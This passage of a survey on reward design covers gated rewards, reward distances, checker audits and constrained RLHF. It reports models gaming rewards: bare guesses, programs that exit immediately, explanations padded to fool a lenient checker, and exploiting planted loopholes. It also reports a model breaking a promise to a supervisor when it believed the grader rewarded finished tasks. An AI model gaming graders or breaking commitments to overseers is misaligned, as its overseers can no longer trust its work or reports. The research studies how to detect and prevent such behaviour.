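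Li and colleagues found the corresponding collapse in their experiments. After training with MO-GRPO, the larger Qwen model had a pass@4 of 0.217 with the brevity reward, about the same as with the equal sum, and 0.021 with the reward for negative answers. Theorem 1 does not cover MO-GRPO, so they calculated its behaviour numerically. With $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, the correct-answer action is unstable if $\eta$ is below 0.18. Above that, the outcome depends on where training starts. When worked solutions are also often short, a short answer is no longer rare and gets a smaller bonus.

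They did not test GDPO. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting, open to the same conflicts between objectives. With equal weights, GDPO's final step only rescales MO-GRPO's advantages, so the guess in the example would keep its lead. Liu and colleagues' better results may be due in large part to their generous limit of 4,000 tokens. On MATH, an easier benchmark, their untrained model was right 93.6 per cent of the time and stayed within the limit 74 per cent of the time, so at least two thirds of its replies were both correct and within the limit. For Li and colleagues' untrained models, the share was below 1 per cent.

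### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG, is the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. It makes one reward the anchor and credits the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With correctness as the anchor, the combined reward is

$$R_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $R_P$ is the correctness reward, $R_A$ the brevity reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the bonus. They used $\lambda = 1$, so a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. In the three-action example, the short-answer action now averages 0.1 and the correct-answer action 0.505.

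A short wrong answer always has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. Theorem 2 shows that training in the three-action model then ends with the correct-answer action from any starting point, if $\eta$ is below 1 and $\rho$ is above 0. This holds for both hard and easy questions, and for any positive $\lambda$.

With TAG and the brevity reward, the larger Qwen model reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the equal sum and 0.634 for correctness alone. Its replies averaged 175 tokens, 44 per cent fewer than with correctness alone. The smaller model scored 0.453 and shortened its replies by 33 per cent. The larger model's accuracy on a single attempt fell more than its pass@4, from 0.503 to 0.438. With the reward for negative answers, pass@4 barely fell, and the larger model scored 0.632 and the smaller 0.494.

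The researchers also trained both models to write programs, with a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds. For the larger model, pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with the equal sum and 0.595 with TAG. TAG's programs ran about a tenth faster than those trained for correctness alone. When the researchers lowered the time limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, training with the equal sum produced programs that exited immediately, and pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.585 for TAG.

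Results on Llama models were more mixed. Llama-3.1-8B had a pass@4 of 0.873 before training. Training on the equal sum with the reward for negative answers reduced it to 0.075, while TAG raised it to 0.936. With the brevity reward, however, TAG's accuracy on a single attempt was 0.627, well below the 0.766 from training on correctness alone, and the baseline that adjusts its brevity weight also stayed above 0.6.

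TAG withholds the bonus from short wrong answers, but the trained model still gives many of them. With TAG, 37 per cent of the larger Qwen model's replies were both short and wrong, compared with 8 per cent after training on correctness alone. The model had learned to be brief in general, including on problems it got wrong.

Gating predates the work of Li and colleagues, who add a proof for a simple case and a procedure for choosing the anchor. A reward published by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette in 2025, and described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), multiplies correctness by one minus a length penalty. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that rewarding brevity only in correct answers made answers shorter and more accurate than rewarding it in all answers. Liu and colleagues added such a gate to GDPO and raised AIME accuracy from 53.1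 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model, although 12.3 per cent of replies then exceeded the limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in training, reports the same fix for a search agent that had been receiving bonuses for grounding and low cost even when its answers were wrong.

### Choosing the anchor

That procedure trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved from the original. Each copy generates replies, and the researchers average the log-ratio of the copy's probability for each token to the original's. This average is the reverse KL divergence per token. It is large when the copy generates replies the original almost never would, such as a bare guess for every problem. The reward whose copy has moved least becomes the anchor.

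The method selected correctness in all eight comparisons that Li and colleagues report for the Qwen models. For the larger model, correctness had the lower divergence, at 1.01 against 4.18 for brevity. Measured on the original model's text, the divergences would have been 0.68 for correctness and 0.15 for brevity, and the method would have selected brevity. This is because that text contains almost no bare guesses, which are where the change shows up. Each trial run uses about a thirteenth as many problems as a full run, so the selection takes fairly little compute.

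Moving little is not the same as being trustworthy, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a designer adds a third reward for polite language, and every reply the model produces already earns it. With no differences in score to learn from, the politeness copy stays where it started and politeness becomes the anchor. Since all replies are polite, the gate is always open, and with $\lambda = 1$ for the other two rewards the formula reduces to

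$$\frac{1 + R_P + R_A}{3}.$$

This ranks answers exactly as the equal sum does, so Theorem 1 applies again. The paper's experiment with three rewards does not test this case, because it combined correctness with rewards for brevity and negative answers, both of which change the model's behavior a lot. A designer who already knows that correctness matters most can avoid the problem by choosing it as the anchor.

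### What the gate leaves open

The guarantee for TAG applies to the same simplified setting as the theorem about collapse. That setting has one question, three actions and yes-or-no rewards, and it replaces each random training update with its average. The success rates $\eta$ and $\rho$ stay fixed, whereas a real model gets better at mathematics as it trains. Convergence can also be very slow. In one example with $\rho = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.95$, the correct-answer action needed 1.2 million updates to reach a probability of 99 per cent.

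*Think Twice* (2026) found a problem with gates in practice. It uses the same three reward levels as TAG with $\lambda = 1$, and these can penalize long correct answers when a question is easy. If a share $p$ of a group's answers is correct and half of those are short, the average reward is $0.75p$. A long correct answer earns 0.5, which is below the average when $p$ is above two thirds. With 12 correct answers out of 16, training therefore makes every long correct answer less likely. To prevent this, *Think Twice* sets the advantage of a correct answer to zero whenever it would be negative.

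*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) supports the idea of the gate: every run that penalised length in wrong answers eventually collapsed, even with a penalty weight of 0.01. But it also concludes that restricting length rewards to correct answers does not guarantee stability. Gates are harder to apply when the main reward is a graded score from a reward model, because someone must choose which score counts as success. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), gates with various thresholds performed worse than ordinary GRPO and made replies too short, while multiplying the score by a length factor shortened replies without lowering the score. TAG's formula would also act as a multiplier if its anchor were a graded score, but Li and colleagues tested only yes-or-no rewards.

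The anchor also has more influence in a gate than in a sum. The correctness reward here checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct and, being short, earns the full reward of 1. A faulty checker would do more damage. If the anchor were the exploitable grader from Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, an empty test would unlock every other reward, and it would earn the bonuses for brevity and speed because it is short and fast.

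## Checking a reward by tests, by distance and by asking several designers

A designer who knew that a checker accepted empty tests would not build a reward on it. OpenAI compared answers with and without goblins only after its models had learned from the faulty reward. Some checks can be done earlier or with less training. An examiner can question an agent about its preferences, a researcher can calculate how far a proxy is from a trusted reward, and a company can ask several designers to write the reward separately.

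### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) wanted a short test that an examiner could give to any robot and that only robots with acceptable values would pass. They treated each objective as a feature, a number that describes a state, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The examiner knows the right weights but not the robot's.

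We can apply such a test to the delivery robot. We ignore noise and keep two features, parcels and close passes, counting close passes as negative numbers. The robot's weights are $w_1$ for parcels and $w_2$ for close passes, so each possible robot corresponds to a point $(w_1, w_2)$ on a plane.

The examiner asks whether the robot prefers a day like Steady, with 24 parcels and two close passes, or one like Sprint, with 30 and seven. A robot prefers Steady if $24w_1 - 2w_2 > 30w_1 - 7w_2$, or $w_2 > 1.2\,w_1$. The answer rules out all weights on one side of a line through the origin. The examiner then asks about Steady and Creep, which delivers 12 parcels with no close passes. If the robot also prefers Steady to Creep, then $w_2 < 6\,w_1$. The two answers leave a wedge of weights in which a close pass offsets between 1.2 and 6 parcels. The owners' weights, 0.2 and 0.6, lie inside it. Asking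 about Steady and Clumsy would not narrow the wedge, because every robot with weights in it prefers Steady.

A test result is valid only for the environment the examiner had in mind. If these four policies are the robot's only options, two right answers prove that it will choose Steady, but not that it has the owners' weights. A robot that counts a close pass as 1.5 parcels would also give both right answers. If a new corridor then made a fifth policy possible, with 26 parcels and three close passes, this robot would switch to it, even though the owners would still prefer Steady by 3.6 to 3.4.

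In a full decision process the robot chooses an action in every state, so there are many more comparisons. For each state, Brown and colleagues take an action $a$ that is best for the owners and an action $b$ that is worse. They calculate the discounted total of each feature if the robot takes $a$ and then follows the owners' best policy, written $\Phi_a$, and the same for $b$. A robot with weights $w'$ must satisfy

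$$w' \cdot (\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0$$

for every such pair. They prove that any robot which does so will choose only policies that are optimal for the owners. The inequality has to be strict because a robot whose weights are all zero would otherwise pass, and such a robot is indifferent between all actions and might do anything. A standard calculation then removes the redundant inequalities. In one gridworld, the owners gain 50 for reaching a green square and lose 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue one. Two questions are enough there. One checks that the robot would rather go to the green square than wander over white ones, and the other that it prefers white squares to blue.

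The proof assumes that the robot always picks an action that maximises its own reward, and that this reward uses the same features as the examiner's. If the robot's reward also gives weight to being near the coffee machine, questions about parcels and close passes may never reveal it. The test also can't reveal anything about an objective that the examiner's own reward omits. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can learn the features, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person tells them and ask for new ones.

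Tests that ask about weights or preferences also require a robot that can answer. If the examiner can only watch which action the robot takes in a given state, exact proof is impossible, because a robot with a randomised policy may act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues therefore use rules of thumb to pick informative states, and the best of these rules was nearly always right in small gridworlds.

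They also tried the harder case in which the examiner cannot write down the weights. A program first asks a person to compare pairs of trips in a driving simulator, then builds a test from the answers. When another program answered in place of the person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of these needed only six questions. In a pilot with people's answers, accuracy was 72 per cent.

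### How far apart two rewards are

When a proxy exists as a formula or a network, a researcher can examine it without questioning or training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why a trained agent's good behaviour can be misleading evidence about its reward. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Bad behaviour can also mislead, because a training algorithm may fail even when the reward is good.

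They propose a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Subtracting one reward from the other would not do, because very different numbers can describe the same aims. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does potential shaping, which assigns each state a height $\Phi(s)$ and pays the agent for climbing:

$$R'(s,a,s') = \lambda R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

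where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$. An engineer might use the extra terms as hints, so that the delivery robot gains a little for approaching a recipient and loses it again for moving away. Over a whole run the hints cancel, except for one term that depends only on where the robot started.

EPIC first removes shaping by averaging each reward over possible states and actions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen sample of transitions and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Rewards that differ only in shaping and scale are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71, and exact opposites at 1.

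The distance limits regret, which here means how much true reward is lost by following the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the true reward. With $R$ as the true reward, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of $R$. The number $K$ depends on the sample. It is large if the best policies often make transitions that the sample rarely includes, and if the sample leaves such transitions out altogether the bound fails. With $K = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is 16,000, so the distance must be tiny before the bound is informative.

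EPIC deliberately ignores how the environment works, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. But suppose two rewards give the same enormous scores for passing through various walls and opposite scores for delivering a parcel. No robot can pass through a wall, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite order. If the sample includes the impossible transitions, their shared scores dominate the correlation, and the EPIC distance between the rewards is small.

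Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the transition probabilities to avoid this. One version replaces each reward with a table showing how much better each action is than the average result of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. It rescales the two tables to the same size and measures the distance between them. STARC distances are 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. If the proxy $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

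$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\; d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. If $U$ were 2 and the distance 0.05, a move that looks like an improvement under the proxy could cost at most a tenth of the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction: for any two rewards, some such move costs at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A large distance is therefore a real warning, which EPIC cannot guarantee.

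The STARC paper compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the best STARC distance the paper highlights had 0.873. For a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the distances had to be estimated from samples. The estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, although the real distance was 0, because random errors add up. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the order was still right. A designer could use such estimates to choose between two proxies, but not to decide that one was safe.

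### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the rankings match, so a proxy at a small nonzero distance ranks some policies differently from the true reward. Over all randomised policies, it must also reverse the order of at least one pair, unless one of the two rewards is constant. This follows from a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues on unhackable rewards, which are rewards that never rank two policies in opposite orders. In any set that contains an open set of policies, including many sets smaller than that of all randomised policies, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically unless one of them is constant there. Containing an open set means roughly that, starting from some policy in the set, one can adjust every action probability slightly in either direction without leaving the set.

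This is because a policy's value is the dot product of the reward with the vector $m(\pi)$ of discounted visit counts, as in Skalse and Abate's proof. Each reward therefore has one direction in which its value rises fastest. If the directions of the two rewards differ at all, some small change in behaviour increases one value and decreases the other, so the two rewards rank the policies before and after that change in opposite order.

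Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best still contain an open set. The same is true of policies that act almost deterministically. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a learned reward is best used to train a policy in a controlled setting, and that people should validate the policy itself before deploying it.

When the set of policies is finite, however, there is nearly always a proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but never reverses their order. This applies to a company choosing among five finished models, or to an agent restricted to deterministic policies. We can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses some pair of policies, and stopping when a pair first ties, just before its order reverses.

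*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this argument needs a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the landlord's robot has only the policies Ground, Top and the coin, which lies halfway between them. Any reward that ties Ground with Top then ties all three, so the proxy no longer distinguishes between any of them. Adding Shuttle takes the set off the line and restores the exception. The correction is small, but the paper also proves a more troubling counterpart result about models of the environment. On large policy sets, a wrong model that affects policy values will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it preserves the whole ranking. For finite sets, there is no general guarantee that a harmless wrong model exists.

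### Auditing a checker before training

Both distances need a second reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing proxy rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group of similar ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead compares a reward with a person's preferences between sets of behaviour, and warns that the result is unreliable if those preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

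*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the true reward can be computed exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are 124,416 possible situations. A language model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. Because the rules are explicit, a program can list every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. It can then score the explanation on how many of the cited features matter and how many of the features that matter are cited.

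The researchers then made seven kinds of faulty checker, each with one defect. One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. Another, the sufficiency checker, tests whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision but allows extra ones. Others ignore irrelevant citations, misread features at random, or use an outdated copy of the rules.

Before any model was trained against them, the checkers scored pairs of prepared explanations of known quality. Selection error is the share of pairs in which a checker gives the worse explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half. The scores also showed whether each checker was optimistic (too high on average) or pessimistic (too low on average). A model with four billion parameters and a true score of 0.731 was then trained against each checker.

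| Checker | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5 per cent of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15 per cent | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads 30 per cent | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |

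Where the table has two scores, they come from two training runs. Under the sufficiency checker, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one example citing eight features when three determined the outcome. On new cases from the first run, the checker gave a score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The researchers had predicted this padding before the run, though they did not timestamp the prediction.

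The decision-only checker had the worst selection error but did less damage, because the model soon stopped learning from it. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps the answers within each group all earned the same reward, leaving no difference to learn from.

Arunkumar and colleagues combine these effects in one formula. The true score lost compared with exact checking is roughly $\beta s u$, where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which rewards differ within a group. They measured $s$ in a second audit, on cases from the training rules. The best fit for $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic checker that also misranks answers rewards some bad behaviour the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

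The researchers developed the formula after the first set of runs, so its fit to those runs doesn't show that it can predict new results. On a second implementation, the sufficiency checker did damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. But the damage was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Optimistic checkers again did more damage for a given selection error. The audit can therefore identify which checkers are likely to fail and how, but it can't predict how badly they will fail.

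The audit found few misrankings by a language model used as the checker, and the trained model reached 0.865, level with exact checking. The researchers had guessed that this checker would be hacked, because its scores were too high at the start of training. In another test, on real access policies, the padding model had the highest combined score of any version, 0.779, although only 70 per cent of the features it cited mattered. It cited almost everything, so it missed very few of the features that mattered, and the rule for combining the scores hid the padding.

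The audit still needs a reference, because someone has to know which of two explanations is better to count the checker's mistakes. But pairs of explanations are much easier to prepare than a complete true reward, and they can be used to test a checker before it is used to train a model.

### Asking several designers

People write many of these rewards, and their mistakes follow patterns. The true measure of a task is often just success or failure, which gives an agent little to learn from, so designers replace it with a reward that also scores intermediate steps. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study in which experts designing rewards tended to judge each combination of state and action by itself, even though a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total reward.

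Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot 10 points for handing over a parcel, 1 point for each second it stands ready beside the recipient, and nothing elsewhere. Handing over the parcel ends the run. If a run can last 60 seconds, a robot that stands beside the recipient and never lets go of the parcel can earn nearly 60 points. Yet each score looks sensible on its own, since handing over is better than waiting and waiting is better than being absent.

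Booth and colleagues also found that designers overfit, adjusting a reward until it works with one learning algorithm and its settings, even though it may not work with others. Outsiders often cannot check for either mistake. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers on autonomous driving, and only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who had argued against scalar rewards, want to make use of designers' mistakes. In a Manifund request for research funding, *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, they propose giving the same task description to several designers, each of whom writes a complete reward. The agent receives these rewards as a vector. One way to combine them is maximin, which chooses the behaviour whose lowest score is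 highest.

Suppose three designers each give three of the delivery robot's behaviours a score out of ten. Ana has made the waiting mistake, and Chloe has forgotten about safety.

| Behaviour | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait beside the recipient | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Deliver at a steady pace | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Deliver recklessly | 8 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

An agent trained on Ana's reward would wait, and one trained on Chloe's would be reckless. Maximin chooses steady delivery, although only Ben's reward ranks it first. If Ben had scored out of one instead of ten, his score would always be the lowest, so his reward alone would determine the choice. The proposal mentions differences of scale as a problem to solve. It also suggests trying the mean or the median, with or without outliers.

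No rule of this kind helps if all three designers make the waiting mistake. If one designer in ten makes it, and they err independently, all three will make it one time in a thousand, but if the mistake comes from a misleading sentence in the task description, all three may make it one time in ten. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley name correlated errors as one of two main risks, but consider them very unlikely in view of Booth and colleagues' analysis. That analysis could also support the opposite conclusion, because if experts typically score one step at a time, they share a habit that leads to errors, even when their numbers differ.

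Software engineers have tested the same premise, that people working separately make independent errors. The proposal was inspired by NASA's work in the 1980s with several independently written versions of a program. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. They ran each version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

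Several versions can still catch one another's errors when failures are correlated, but less often than multiplying small probabilities suggests. Reward design may be harder because Knight and Leveson's programmers had a specification that defined the right output, whereas a reward designer is writing the specification. Anything missing from the task description may be missing from every reward. Under the proposal, language models might also write some of the rewards. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar text, seem even less likely to err independently than people who went to different universities.

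The planned experiment would help settle this by comparing the combined agent with agents trained on each designer's reward alone. It would use the rewards that Booth and colleagues collected, in environments where the researchers know the true reward. The proposal describes work planned from mid-2025 and contains no results.

### A right reward and an agent that follows the grader

Even if the designers agree and their reward is right, the agent may have learned the wrong aim. For example, two models could be trained with a reward for honest reports. One reports honestly because the developers want honesty, while the other does so because it expects the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) to reward honesty. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models behave identically and earn the same reward, so training does not favor either. Højmark, Scheurer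 and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests for the problem by planting loopholes in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and using a program to record whether a model exploits them. Twelve models did so in 17 per cent of runs on average, but the rates depended heavily on the loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28 per cent of runs. In a smaller experiment with five models, forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. These tests record what a model does but not why, and a model that leaves the file alone may be disposed not to cheat or may have detected the test.

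Højmark and colleagues try to tell these apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. Putting the claim in the prompt would be unreliable, because models can recognise it as a test. The researchers instead fine-tune the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain feature $f$ and company leaders who want its opposite. For a second copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

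$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{leaders want } f),$$

the difference in how often the two copies produce $f$. The opposition is essential. In early experiments with only one party's preference in the documents, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), checks the method on models with known aims. The researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. In another version, which Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, the average gap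 in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

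In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who demanded honesty, a late version of the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who demanded finished tasks, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The late version's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it had read any of the documents, so the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

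These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the results cover particular coding and honesty tasks. But the results undermine the assumption behind a driving test for agents. Brown and colleagues' examiner infers the robot's weights from its answers, which works only if the answers express the robot's own reward. A reward-seeking model may give whatever answers it predicts the examiner will reward. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it predicted that graders would reward that choice.

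## Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

With a weighted sum, designers have to say how much of one objective they would give up for a unit of another. Naming a limit is often easier. The delivery robot's owners may know they will tolerate three close passes a day, but not how many parcels a close pass is worth. A Markov decision process with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. In its standard form, the limits apply to expected total costs.

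*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Peking University, applied this approach to language models, aiming to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping the harmfulness of its replies under a limit. At the time, developers who used several reward models were adjusting the weights between them by hand.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. The second reply is more helpful but also more harmful. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a worker must pick one of them and so has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Another worker may weigh them differently.

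The researchers therefore asked for separate judgements. Seventy workers, whom a data-labelling firm had picked from about 200 candidates, first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked replies to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between workers was slightly higher with separate judgements, at 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

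The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on both the harm rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels. Rankings alone do not fix a zero point. Adding 10 to every cost would leave every comparison unchanged, so a limit on cost would have no meaning. The labels fix the zero point, because the cost model is trained to give harmful replies a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The rankings matter too, since harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

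### A multiplier that rises while the limit is exceeded

Dai and colleagues wanted no reply at all to have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that for every possible reply, so they replaced this requirement with one on the average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the reply, $R$ for the reward model's score and $C$ for the cost model's. The designer chooses $d$. If $d$ is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

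Training enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily harm counts against reward. The language model learns from $R - \lambda C$, divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the scale steady. In an invented example, the full answer to the serial-killer question has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5, and the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. With a multiplier of 0.5, the scores before division are 3.5 for the full answer and 3 for the refusal, so training favours the full answer. With a multiplier of 1, they are 1 and 5, so training favours the refusal.

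The multiplier changes during training according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k + d),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the speed. In the third round of training, the researchers started with $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$. If the average cost at that point were −1, it would exceed the limit of −3 by 2. The logarithm of the multiplier would rise from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and the multiplier itself to about 1.083. Harm would then have 52 per cent of the total weight instead of 50. If the average cost were −5, the multiplier would fall to about 0.923. The size of each step also depends on $\lambda$ itself. After a long safe stretch has brought the multiplier down to 0.1, an excess of 2 raises it by only 0.8 per cent, so the method reacts slowly to a relapse.

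At any moment, then, the model is training on a weighted sum, but the weights change with the measured cost. This can make the policy swing back and forth, as the delivery robot shows. With a ceiling of three close passes a day and no term for noise, Sprint scores $30 - 7\lambda$ and Steady scores $24 - 2\lambda$. Below a multiplier of 1.2, the robot follows Sprint and makes seven close passes, which raises the multiplier. Above 1.2, it follows Steady and makes two, and the multiplier falls again. If it ends up following Sprint one day in five, it averages three close passes and 25.2 parcels a day over training. But an engineer who stops training and saves the current policy gets either Sprint or Steady, and Sprint breaks the limit every day. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) similarly objects that the guarantee of Dai and colleagues' method holds only on average across training iterations.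 A language model can change more gradually than a robot with three policies, so its swings may be smaller.

### What three rounds of training achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds, each with new labels, a new reward model and a new cost model. From the second round on, researchers also tried to draw harmful replies from the latest model, and added the prompts that succeeded to the training prompts.

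On the evaluation prompts, workers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. The researchers also compared the models using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. When people judged the replies, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means that people would prefer its reply about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

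The team also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the moving multiplier. Testing seven weights does not rule out a fixed weight that would match it, because a designer who knew where the multiplier would settle could use that value from the start. The moving multiplier's practical advantage is that the designer does not need to know that value in advance.

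The multiplier's share of the fall in harmful replies is harder to determine, because new prompts, fresh labels and the deliberate attacks also contributed and the study does not measure their effects separately. In the third round, when the model was already safe enough, training mostly maintained harmlessness instead of increasing it. This is consistent with a limit on harm, whereas a strict ranking that put harm first would prioritise any further reduction in harm over helpfulness.

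### Stopping where a reward model stops tracking quality

Constraints can also guard against faults in the reward models. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) uses them to keep each reward model's score within the range where it is a good proxy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a version of this method and explains how to find that range. This involves training a model to maximise the reward without restraint, then plotting its score from a more trusted evaluator against the reward. The two rise together at first, and the useful range ends where the trusted score stops rising.

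For instance, a reward model for friendliness might give a chatbot 0.2 at the start of training, when people rate its replies 5 out of 10. By the time the reward reaches 0.6, people's ratings have risen to 7. By 0.9 they have dropped to 4, because the chatbot now gushes. The designer therefore sets the target for friendliness at 0.6, and the goal of training changes to reaching that target while staying as close as possible to the original model. With several reward models, each has its own target and a multiplier that serves as its weight and changes during training. Once a reward has reached its target, it no longer needs a large weight, and raising it further brings little benefit.

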